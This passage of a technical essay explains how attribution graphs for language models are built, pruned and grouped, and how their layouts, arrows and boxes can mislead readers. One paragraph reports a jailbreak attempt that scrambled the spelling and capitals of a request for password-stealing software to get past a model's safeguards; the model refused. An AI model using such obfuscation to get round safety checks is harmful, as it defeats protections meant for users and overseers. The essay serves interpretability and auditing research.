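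A layout chosen for convenience can suggest an order that the computation doesn't have. Ameisen and colleagues' diagram of a model adding 36 and 59 has a path on the left that estimates the size of the sum, a path on the right that works out its last digit, and another of intermediate precision between them. Neither the left nor the right path has to finish before the other starts. When the researchers suppressed the last-digit features, the rough estimate stayed mostly intact, and suppressing the features for the estimate didn't affect the last digit. A designer could swap the two paths without changing any links, but as drawn, a person used to reading from left to right might conclude that the model makes a rough estimate first and then corrects the last digit.

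A layout can also mislead when it reflects real differences in layer. Suppose one box contains features from layers 5 to 12 and another contains features from layers 8 to 14. The designer will probably put the first box lower, which is reasonable, but it will then look as if the first step ended before the second began, even though the two overlap for five layers in the network.

### One graph drawn twice

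*Human Perception of Laid-Out Graphs* includes two drawings of the same five-node graph. In the first, two nodes seem to control the other three, while in the second all five seem equal. Different drawings of the same circuit can also give different impressions of which elements are in control.

An invented circuit shows how a model completes the prompt "In her lunchbox was a juicy fruit, an" with "apple". It has five nodes: "juicy" and "fruit" in layer 2, "apples" and "say a food" in layer 8, and the output. "Juicy" and "fruit" each link to both "apples" and "say a food", and those two each link to the output, for a total of six links.

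A designer could put the nodes in one row, in the order juicy, fruit, apples, say a food, output, with curved arrows for the links that pass over other nodes. Or the designer could use three levels, with the two words at the bottom, the two layer-8 features above them and the output at the top. On the evidence about nearness, centre and order, the two drawings should give roughly these impressions:

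| | In one row | By layer | In the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Five | Three | Every route from a word to the output has two links |
| "Juicy" and "fruit" | First step and second step | Two equal inputs | Same layer, same outgoing links, no link between them |
| "Apples" | The centre of the process | One of two intermediate features | Same number of links as "say a food" |
| "Say a food" | A later step that uses the result of "apples" | Something that happens alongside "apples" | No link from "apples" |
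| Link from "juicy" to "say a food" | A shortcut past two steps | An ordinary link | Crosses the same layers as the other links from the words |

Someone reading the row from left to right may infer that the model detects that the object is juicy, identifies it as a fruit, narrows this down to apples, prepares to name a food and writes the word. But no link supports two of these four transitions, from "juicy" to "fruit" and from "apples" to "say a food". The order is also partly arbitrary. Every arrow would still point to the right if the two words, or the two layer-8 features, were swapped, so the same graph supports four different five-step sequences.

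Drawing the circuit by layer removes these impressions but creates others. "Apples" and "say a food" now look equally important, although one might contribute ten times as much to the output. Two nodes side by side may also look like a group, even if they share only a layer.

Standard layout advice, such as avoiding crossed links, may not lead a designer to the better drawing. With straight links, the layered version always has one crossing, between the diagonal links from the words to the layer-8 features. The row version can avoid crossings if the designer curves some arrows above the nodes and others below.

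## What an arrow in an attribution graph measures

Whatever the layout of an attribution graph, each arrow represents a single number, the amount that one feature added to another's input on one prompt in a modified copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues make that copy in four steps, all of which affect what the arrow means.

### Building the copy

To build an attribution graph, researchers first train a transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream and one or more decoder vectors that write to it. The dot product of the stream and the encoder vector is the feature's pre-activation. If the pre-activation is above a threshold, it becomes the feature's activation, and the feature writes its decoder vectors scaled by that value. Otherwise, the activation is zero and the feature writes nothing.

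Training pushes the transcoder to reproduce the MLP output with as little feature activity as possible. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was roughly 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, the largest had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

The second step replaces the MLP layers with the transcoder, which gives the replacement model. Running on its own, the 18-layer version chose the same next token as the original model on half of the test prompts, which left out the easiest cases. Errors in early layers feed into later ones and build up.

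Half isn't enough to explain a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's version of it, and add that difference back as a constant, called an error node. The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt, because the constants would be wrong for any other.

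Error nodes guarantee the exact match even if the transcoder has learned nothing, because they would then supply the whole MLP output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets a harder standard, which error nodes don't guarantee: a replacement model should explain the behaviour on its own and respond to changes in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve around one point, which is accurate at that point but less so further away.

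The last step is to freeze two quantities at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. One is the attention pattern, which is how much each head takes from each token position. The other is the normalisation denominator, a measure of the stream's overall size by which the model divides the stream before a layer reads it. Both normally change with the stream in complicated ways. Once they are fixed, the path from one feature's output to the next feature's input involves only addition and multiplication by constants, so each source's contribution can be calculated exactly and separately from the others. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used this property to find circuits with a single forward and backward pass.

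### From the formula to a number

The value of the arrow from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt. The effective weight, w(s → t), is how much the target's pre-activation rises for each unit of that activation, with attention and normalisation frozen and no other feature in between.

The effective weight is the sum of contributions along many routes. At each attention layer between the two features, the source's contribution can stay where it is in the residual stream or pass through a head, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix and by the frozen amount of attention. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so three intervening attention layers give 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations of heads and direct connections, before counting the token positions the contribution could pass through. The arrow shows only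 the total, so two routes that contribute +5 and −4 produce the same arrow as a single route that contributes +1.

The software starts from the target's encoder vector and computes the weights from all earlier nodes in one backward pass through the frozen model, so it doesn't have to list the routes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports that a whole graph takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

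All the arrows into a feature add up to its pre-activation, apart from a constant that some transcoders include. In the invented lunchbox circuit, suppose that "apples" receives arrows from "fruit", "juicy" and a third feature, "citrus", and that its threshold is 1:

| Source | Activation | Effective weight | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fruit" | 6 | 0.5 | +3.0 |
| "Juicy" | 2 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| "Citrus" | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
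| Pre-activation of "apples" | | | 3.5 |

The total is above the threshold, so "apples" is active at 3.5. "Fruit" has the largest arrow although its weight is only half that of "juicy", because it is much more active on this prompt. The negative arrow means that "citrus" makes "apples" less active. In a drawing that doesn't mark signs, this arrow would look like a third source of support.

Arrows into the output work almost the same way, but their target is a logit, which Hanna and Ameisen measure relative to the average over the whole vocabulary. They studied the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which their largest model continues with "an" because the next word will be "accountant". They think much of the influence on "an" comes from features that raise both "a" and "an". With this baseline, an arrow from such a feature helps explain why the model wrote an article, but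 not why it chose "an" over "a", which is probably what the reader wants to know.

An attribution graph can also target a number other than a single logit. The software library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) can trace the difference between two logits. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps the usual construction but replaces the logit with the score of a probe, a direction in the residual stream that researchers use to detect a concept. The arrows then trace what made the concept detectable, whether or not the model's output mentions it.

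### Four readings of the arrow

A reader could take an arrow from "fruit" to "apples" to mean that "fruit" happens before "apples", sends information to it, is necessary for it, or would have the same effect on it in other prompts. The calculation behind the arrow supports some of these readings much more than others.

An arrow runs from an earlier layer to a later one, and never from a later token position to an earlier one. But the "fruit" feature may still be affecting later layers after the "apples" feature becomes active, particularly if the transcoder lets a feature write to many later layers.

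"Sends information to" is the closest to what Ameisen and colleagues calculate. In the local replacement model, the source writes a vector to the residual stream, and some of it reaches the target's input. This is true of the original model only to the extent that the transcoder's features match what that model's MLP layers write. Even then, a feature that was equally active on every prompt could have a large arrow while giving the target no information about the current one. Features that mark a prompt as a maths problem are a milder case, since they are active for every sum. Ameisen and colleagues often leave them out of their simplified diagrams as boring but necessary.

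A single arrow doesn't show whether one feature is necessary for another. In the lunchbox example, removing "fruit" leaves "apples" with a pre-activation of 0.5, which is below the threshold, so "apples" switches off. Removing "juicy" leaves 1.5, so "apples" stays active. If "citrus" were absent, "apples" would also stay active without "fruit", with a pre-activation of 2.0. "Fruit" would then no longer be necessary, even though its own arrow would be unchanged.

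This calculation holds every other feature fixed. Hanna and colleagues distinguish the direct effect that an arrow shows from a feature's total effect, which is the change in the output when the feature is set to zero and everything after it can respond. The original model can also respond in ways that the frozen copy cannot. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried to redirect the attention of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and had to alter roughly 3–10% of the heads to change the answer. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a head in a later layer starts. They needed to alter fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention. Ameisen and colleagues think it is too strict to require that a mechanism be necessary, because they often find several mechanisms contributing in parallel.

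The least safe of the four readings is that a feature would have the same effect in other prompts. If the activation of "fruit" is 1 on another prompt, its arrow shrinks from 3.0 to 0.5. The effective weight can change too, because it includes the frozen attention. Only the part of an arrow that runs directly along the residual stream has the same weight on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight. The residual stream doesn't cross token positions, so an arrow between two positions has no such part. In the acronym diagram, all influence from "Analytics" to "say _A" at the end of the prompt passes through attention heads, which could attend elsewhere on a different prompt.

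Even a large virtual weight may never matter, because millions of features share the residual stream and almost any two of them have some connection by accident. Ameisen and colleagues compared the virtual weights of 1,000 features with the features' activity on about 150 million tokens. Among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. When they looked only at features active on the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, however, they could make sense of most of the connections. For example, features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both feed features for saying a number that ends in 5. An arrow from a "6 + 9" feature in one graph therefore probably represents something general about how the replacement model adds, but establishing that took data from 10,000 sums.

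### Why the information moved

Freezing attention makes the arrows exact, but the graph then can't show why a head attended to one token rather than another, which for some prompts is the main thing to explain.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has arrows from "Sally" features on the earlier name to "say Sally" features and to the output. These arrows show that the model wrote "Sally" because the name was in the text, which is obvious from the prompt, but they don't explain why it repeated that word and not another. Research on much smaller models had already found that some attention heads attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and in this prompt "Sally" followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede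 that their method is a kind of step backwards here.

In another example, the model has to say when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. It answers B. The main route in the graph runs from a feature for the letter B at the correct option to the output B. This route doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. A model that preferred the second option could produce much the same arrow, so an auditor couldn't tell from this graph whether the model knew the answer.

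Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover attention. A head's attention score, which determines where it attends, is the product of a query, computed at the position that receives the information, and a key, computed at a position that might supply it. Writing the stream at each position as a sum of features turns this product into a sum over pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side. The pairs with the largest terms suggest why the score was high. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each arrow.

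For "Aunt Sally", they found that the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped copying the name and predicted generic aunt names instead. In the World War II question, the heads attended to option B because of "correct answer" features on its text. They always attended more to correct answers, and this effect was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

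In one of their examples, the model answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. The original graphs would barely have explained this. In both cases, features on the word "banana" have strong arrows to the features that lead to the answer. These input features differ slightly between the two prompts, but not in a way that accounts for the opposite answers. The difference is in which heads carry the arrows. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does when it doesn't. The model compares the colour with the fruit when it computes the attention scores, so a diagram that shows only the arrows omits the step on which the answer depends.

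Adding attention complicates the graph. With 100 active features on each side, a single attention score involves 10,000 feature pairs. The method explains each score separately, but how much a head attends to one position depends on its scores for the others, so a full explanation also has to cover why the other positions received less attention. To avoid the huge number of routes through several heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which find features in the residual stream itself. Their arrows run only between neighbouring layers and pass through the original MLP layers, which aren't linear. This makes an arrow more likely to be specific to its prompt or impossible to interpret.

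Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead changed the model by giving GPT-2 extra training that penalised connections between tokens. Afterwards, an average head used only 0.22% of these connections, and the model predicted text almost as well as before. They then traced the arrow from "large" to "small" for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Accounting for 80% of this arrow took more than forty heads in the ordinary model and five in the sparse model. Over ten graphs, accounting for 90% of an average arrow took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions in the sparse model.

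These figures give an idea of how much a single arrow can contain in an ordinary model. The retraining is less useful to an auditor judging a model already in use, because the sparse version may divide the work between its heads differently.

Explaining attention is still an open problem. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write that the field lacks tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token, and they propose one. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, treats attention as constant and leaves explaining it to future work. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs that a team at Fudan University developed, which have separate nodes for attention and are available for one small model. Auditors can therefore encounter attribution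 graphs with or without an account of attention, and need to check which kind they have.

### Starting points that aren't

Prompt tokens and error nodes both have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so both look like starting points. This is correct for the tokens, but an error node has no incoming arrows because it is a recorded constant. The activity it represents had causes in the original model, which the graph can't show.

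Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for password-stealing software, with spelling and capitals scrambled to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. They note that the transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This is a problem for auditors, who often test models with such unusual input.

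One measure of the problem is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. For the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer. Even in the better graph, error nodes account for about two-fifths of the influence. Progress since then has been gradual. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a gain of 0.04 from letting the number of active features vary between layers. Lindsey and colleagues say that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

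The full interactive graph includes the error nodes, but the simplified diagrams are made from features. A box whose main input is an error node may therefore have few or no incoming arrows, and a reader may mistake it for the origin of the computation. In the World War II question, for example, Kamath and colleagues could explain how "correct answer" features attracted attention, but error nodes hid much of how the model had worked out which answer was correct.

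Inactive features leave a gap that is harder to notice. A feature with zero activation has arrows of zero, so the graph leaves it out, even though its inactivity may be the reason for the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found "can't answer" features that are suppressed when a question is about a familiar subject. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. This suppression doesn't happen if the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented person. A standard graph for the Jordan question shows his name leading to the answer, but omits the "can't answer" features and what suppressed them. The answer seems to start with the name, although it also depended on suppressing the model's tendency to decline.

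Researchers can add inactive features to a graph if they already suspect those features matter. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts with known and unknown names. Without a comparison like this, an auditor who wants to know why a model didn't refuse a harmful request probably won't find the relevant features in the graph.

### Similar arrows from other methods

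The boxes in the head-level diagram that Wang and colleagues drew for GPT-2 small are attention heads, whereas an attribution graph represents attention heads as part of its arrows. For the sentence about Mary and John, their diagram has a box for the heads that copy "Mary" to the output. In an attribution graph of the same sentence, those heads would be part of an arrow from "Mary" features to the output.

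Wang and colleagues' diagram also has boxes for heads that stop the copying heads from attending to "John". These heads act on the copying heads' queries, and the diagram distinguishes arrows into a head's query from arrows into its key or value. An attribution graph with frozen attention has no arrow for this effect. A reader comparing the two diagrams might conclude that the attribution graph is evidence against this step, when the method can't detect it.

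| | Wang and colleagues | Ameisen and colleagues | Kamath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Attention heads | Transcoder features | Features of the residual stream |
| Basis for an arrow | Change in the output when experimenters replace what one head passes to another | Amount the source adds to the target's input | Estimated contribution to a feature in the next layer |
| Prompts | Average over many | One | One |
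| Influence on where heads attend | Included | Left out | Explained separately for each head |

The sizes of the arrows aren't comparable either. Wang and colleagues compare the original sentence with one that has different names, so their measurement excludes anything a head contributes equally to both sentences. It also excludes anything that raises "Mary" and "John" by the same amount. Ameisen and colleagues count the source's whole contribution, relative to the source being inactive. A feature that prepares the model to write a name, but not any particular one, could therefore have a large arrow in the attribution graph and no connection in a diagram made by Wang's method.

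An average over many prompts supports a claim about the whole task better than a single prompt does, but it may describe none of those prompts well. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the scores of individual connections in GPT-2 small varied widely between inputs, even on the narrow task of completing a range of years with a later year. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that good average results can hide failures on particular inputs, and cites a finding that circuits for single prompts in the Mary-and-John task fall into families.

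It is less clear how much the wording of the prompts matters. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), rephrasing the same input can produce a substantially different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, however, found that paraphrasing changed circuits less than resampling the original examples did. Draye and colleagues got largely the same results whether they ranked components by scores for single sentences or by averages. So an average sometimes describes the individual cases quite well, but a reader can't tell from the arrow when it does.

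Two attribution graphs can also look nearly identical but differ in how they are built. *ADAG* uses the same general layout of tokens, intermediate nodes and outputs, but its intermediate nodes are the model's own MLP neurons. It leaves the model's forward pass intact and changes only the backward pass used to compute the arrows. Its arrows depend on how well a linear approximation describes the neurons they pass through, not on whether a transcoder has learned the right features.

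## How pruning and grouping produce a short chain

A full attribution graph has too many arrows to read, so software prunes the nodes and edges with little computed influence on the output. An analyst then merges similar features into supernodes and draws the few that seem to matter most.

Some simplification is unavoidable because, as Ameisen and colleagues report, even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Most of the deleted features contribute very little on their own, but many small contributions can add up to as much as one large one. Deleting them can make a computation with many parallel parts look like a short chain.

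### How the software ranks nodes

To compute the ranking, the software first takes the absolute value of each arrow and divides it by the total of the absolute values of all arrows into the same node. Each node's inputs then add up to 1. In the lunchbox circuit, "apples" received +3.0 from "fruit", +2.0 from "juicy" and −1.5 from "citrus". The absolute values total 6.5, so the shares are 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23.

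A feature can also affect the output through other features. The strength of a route is the product of the shares along it, and a feature's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its routes to the output. If the matrix A holds the shares, A² covers all routes of two links, A³ all routes of three, and so on. The software adds them up in one calculation, where I is the identity matrix:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

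Suppose "apples" supplies 0.7 of the output's input, "say a food" supplies the other 0.3, and "fruit" supplies half the input of "say a food". The influence of "fruit" on the output is then 0.46 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.47. "Citrus" scores 0.23 × 0.7 = 0.16, entirely because it makes "apples" less active. A high score therefore doesn't mean a feature supports the output.

If the graph includes several possible next tokens, each counts in proportion to its probability. A feature that matters only for a token with a 5% probability gets a low score. This could be a problem for an auditor who wants to understand a harmful answer that the model rarely gives.

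The software sorts the nodes by influence and keeps them from the top down until they account for 80% of the total influence. It then recalculates the shares among the remaining nodes and scores each edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it points to. Finally, it keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total edge score in this reduced graph.

Some evidence suggests the ranking is sensible. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. A feature's influence tracked the size of the shift better than its activation or its direct arrow to the output did. But this test removed features one at a time, so it couldn't show what happens when pruning removes hundreds together.

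### What the thresholds leave

With these settings, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss with a completeness score. This is the share of the nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. Both error nodes and pruned nodes count as unexplained. For another prompt that ends in an acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", they give these results:

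| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Moving from 0.95 to 0.90 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04, while moving from 0.80 to 0.70 removes 28 nodes and lowers it by 0.12. The first nodes removed are minor, but each further removal tends to lower completeness more as the graph approaches a size that someone could take in at a glance.

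Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds of 80% and 98% arbitrary, and say they chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping graphs to a manageable size. Hanna and Ameisen use the same thresholds, after limiting the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features. *DifFRACT* applies the same measure of influence to an image generator, where the graphs start with about a thousand nodes and 100,000 edges.

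Other choices produce very different graphs. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Patel and colleagues use a threshold of 40% and show a 42-feature graph of Google's Gemma 2 2B model. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses a threshold of 95% for the same prompt and model, and starts from 1,182 features. The two teams used different transcoders, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the number of nodes in such a graph is a poor measure of how complicated the model's computation is.

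### A chain against ten parallel features

Total influence is the sum of every node's influence, so a long route counts once for each feature on it. "80% of the influence" therefore doesn't mean "80% of the reasons for the output". An invented graph shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose half of the output's input comes through a chain of four features, each of which gets all its input from the one before. The other half comes from ten parallel features, which each supply 0.05 directly to the output. Each feature in the chain has an influence of 0.5, because everything it contributes reaches the output through the last link. If only features are ranked, the chain has a combined influence of 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, and the parallel features have 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The software keeps the top features that make up 80% of the total, which is 2.0 out of 2.5. It therefore keeps the four features in the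 chain and deletes all ten parallel features, along with half of the output's direct input.

A shorter chain that supplied the same half of the input would leave room for some of the parallel features:

| Features in the chain | Total influence | Parallel features kept | Output's direct input kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6 of 10 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 of 10 | 70% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2 of 10 | 60% |
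| 4 | 2.5 | 0 of 10 | 50% |

The parallel features are the same in every row, so they disappear only because the other route has more steps. When the software recalculates the shares before pruning edges, the last link of the four-feature chain goes from supplying half of the output's input to supplying all of it. A reader of the resulting graph would see one unbroken sequence.

The completeness score would be high even though the output gets only half of its input from surviving nodes. The four features in the chain get all of theirs, so the weighted average is (0.5 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.83. The replacement score, which follows influence from the prompt to the output, would be 0.50. The two scores also diverged in practice for the sentence about examiner interviews, where completeness was almost the same with a cross-layer transcoder (0.80) as with per-layer ones (0.78), despite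 a large gap in replacement scores.

The example shows that the rule can turn a mixed computation into a chain, but not how often it does so. Real features usually have many sources, so influence shrinks with each step along a route. If each feature in the chain got only 60% of its input from the one before, the four would score 0.50, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.11, and the parallel features would be somewhat more likely to survive pruning. Anyone with the full graph can check a particular case by adding up the shares of the output's input that pruning removed.

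Long chains also occur, especially with per-layer transcoders. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made only of Copenhagen features, which mostly passed the same signal from layer to layer. A cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1. The pruning rule would count the repeated signal many times in the per-layer graph, so the bias towards chains is probably stronger there.

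### How much of the output a small graph recovers

Influence scores are estimates. A more direct test is to run the model with only the selected parts and compare its predictions with the full model's.

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, pruned ten language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They treated each model as a graph whose edges are single operations, such as one attention head carrying information from one token to another. They built a smaller graph backward from the output, repeatedly adding the available edge that made up the largest share of its target's input. They then set all the other edges to zero.

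About 0.1% of the edges recovered the most likely next token. About 1% recovered the leading tokens that together hold 40–60% of the probability, and going beyond that took roughly ten times as many edges. Kervadec and colleagues think these later gains come from many fairly independent paths adding up. The extra edges were mostly in later layers, and attention heads made up a growing share of them.

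A small subgraph may be enough to explain why the model's first choice was "Austin", but not how likely the model was to say something else. Small subgraphs also did somewhat worse when the model was uncertain or the next word was rare. The correlation with uncertainty was positive in all ten models but averaged only 0.22.

Even the small core is too big to draw. For an input of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about five million of these edges, and 0.1% of them is about 5,000. Kervadec and colleagues ranked edges by size, not by measured effect, so a better way of choosing them might find a smaller core. The 0.1% figure also doesn't apply directly to attribution graphs, where one arrow can combine thousands of routes through attention heads. For the same reason, a diagram with ten arrows may represent a much larger computation than it appears to.

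Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, ran a similar test on transcoder features, using the task in which the model has to choose Mary over John. They measured how much of the full model's preference for the right name the kept features recovered. A score of 1 means all of it, and 0 means no more than a baseline with changed names. With 50 features per prompt, average scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.34, depending on the model and the ranking method. With 200, they ranged from 0.37 to 0.55.

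The scores varied a lot between prompts, and the ranking methods differed from the one Ameisen and colleagues use. Even so, 200 features is more than a person can easily follow, and those features recovered only about half of the preference. Chen and colleagues focused on graphs of up to 200 features because they think people understand graphs less well at sizes like 400.

The scores may be low partly because features can matter together without mattering separately. If a feature has a threshold of 1 and two sources supply 0.6 each, neither source can activate it alone. Chen and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to borderline features that worked well with ones already selected. With 50 features, this raised the average score from 0.27 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.29 to 0.34 in the other, but it made no difference with 200. Interactions between pairs evidently explain only a small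 part of the shortfall.

Another approach makes preserving the output a condition of pruning. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) gives each block, attention head, MLP layer and neuron a mask with a value from 0 to 1. A component behaves normally when its mask is 1, and when its mask is 0 it behaves as it would for an altered prompt, such as one with a different year. Training adjusts all the masks together, with one penalty for changing the model's predictions and another for each component kept.

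Under this rule, ten small features that jointly supply half the output would be hard to delete, because deleting them would change the predictions. Haider and colleagues also found that many neurons inside components that coarser methods had judged important are irrelevant, so a large box can overstate how much of the model takes part. On the Mary-and-John task, however, every MLP layer was essential. The method's size penalty still favours small circuits, so if two components do the same job, training may drop one of them.

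### From features to boxes

Pruning leaves individual features, but a supernode diagram shows them in groups. For example, the acronym prompt activates three features on the word "Digital" that respond to it in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues put all three in one box because only the word's first letter matters here and the features have positive arrows to the same later nodes.

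Merging features can make a diagram more accurate as well as simpler. Transcoders often divide one useful concept among many narrow features, each of which captures only part of it. Ameisen and colleagues tried twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A single "say during" box is a better description of what the model does than any one of those features. But the box would contain different features on another prompt, so two diagrams with the same label don't necessarily show the same part of the network.

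There is no fixed rule for which features to group together. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, sometimes ones with similar effects on the output, and sometimes ones with similar arrows. They choose according to the claim they want to make about the mechanism. This is a reasonable way to illustrate a finding, but it makes the diagram weak as independent evidence, because an analyst who expects three steps can look for groupings that produce three boxes. Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge.

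To calculate the arrow from a source group S to a target group T, they take a weighted average over the features t in T:

edge(S → T) = Σₜ [external(t) × (sum of t's shares from S)] ÷ Σₜ external(t)

Here external(t) is the fraction of t's input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose T contains two features. The first gets all its input from outside, including 0.6 from S. The second gets 0.8 of its input from the first and 0.1 from S, so its external fraction is 0.2. The arrow from S to T has a strength of (1.0 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ 1.2 = 0.52. A plain average would give 0.35. With the weighting, features that mostly repeat a signal from within the group lower the arrow's strength less. But the drawing no longer shows that S acts almost entirely on the first feature, or that the second depends on the first.

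Merging can also hide a loop. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other in a chain. If an analyst puts each kind in one box, arrows should connect the two boxes in both directions. An arrow only from Copenhagen to Denmark would suggest that the model looks up the country just once.

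Boxes that look alike can have very different contents. In the acronym diagram, "say D_" stands for six features and "say _A" for one. Reversing the activity of "say _A" had a minor effect on the output, which became visible when the researchers made the intervention five times as strong. In a diagram about Michael Jordan's sport, the "Michael Jordan" box includes features for the name Michael, features for other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name.

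The last simplification leaves out boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their published schematics account for, because these often omit the "boring" but necessary parts. The small diagram that most people see therefore lacks the completeness and replacement scores that come with the full graph.

Human annotators use only a small part of the pruned graph. Patel and colleagues examined 15 hand-annotated graphs and found an average of 34 features in about seven boxes. When they pruned graphs for the same prompts at 70%, about 585 features remained.

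### Automatic grouping and its tests

Several teams tried to automate grouping in 2026. Patel and colleagues had a language model describe each feature, sort the 50 most influential ones into named groups, assign the rest, and then merge or drop groups. To compare these groups with human ones, they asked a language model to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a given group. The model chose correctly 67% of the time for human groups and 93% for automatic ones, but the automatic groups were much larger. When the researchers limited automatic grouping to the top 50 features, which made the groups similar in size to the human ones, the model chose correctly 81% of the time.

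The instructions tell the language model to produce "a cohesive attribution graph". Each group should seem connected to at least one other, and the model should drop groups with no clear link to the prompt's "reasoning chain" or the predicted output, with exceptions for competing answers such as neighbouring states. If the finished diagram looks like a coherent line of reasoning, that is partly because the program removed groups that didn't fit one. The program also ignores each feature's layer and token position and the arrows between features, so it chooses the steps without any information about their order.

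The program found a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The language model had access to the question and the likely answers, which strongly suggested what to look for. Interventions gave stronger evidence, because suppressing those groups lowered the probability of the right answer and amplifying them raised it.

Addition, which uses separate paths for the rough size and the last digit, was much harder. Patel and colleagues ran their program on about 200 sums, and only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most had names like "plus sign" or a digit. On a sample of these graphs, the language model still identified the right feature 87% of the time. So the test measures whether a group is coherent, and a diagram can pass it without showing how the model adds.

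*ADAG* bases its groups more on what each neuron does. For every neuron, it records how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron and how much the neuron contributed to each possible output. It groups neurons only if they are similar in both respects, which largely prevents a group from mixing neurons with opposite effects. With 16 groups, 0.1% of pairs within a group had fully opposing effects, compared with 14–20% for standard clustering methods. The researchers still set the number of groups by hand. For readability, their main diagram of the Dallas question shows only the 50 strongest edges between groups and omits any group left without one.

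The descriptions in *ADAG* also come from language models. To score a description, another model uses it to predict the group's inputs or effects on the output. Automatic descriptions did about as well as an expert's for inputs (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 and 0.65). The comparison favours the automatic descriptions, because the researchers used the best-scoring of 20.

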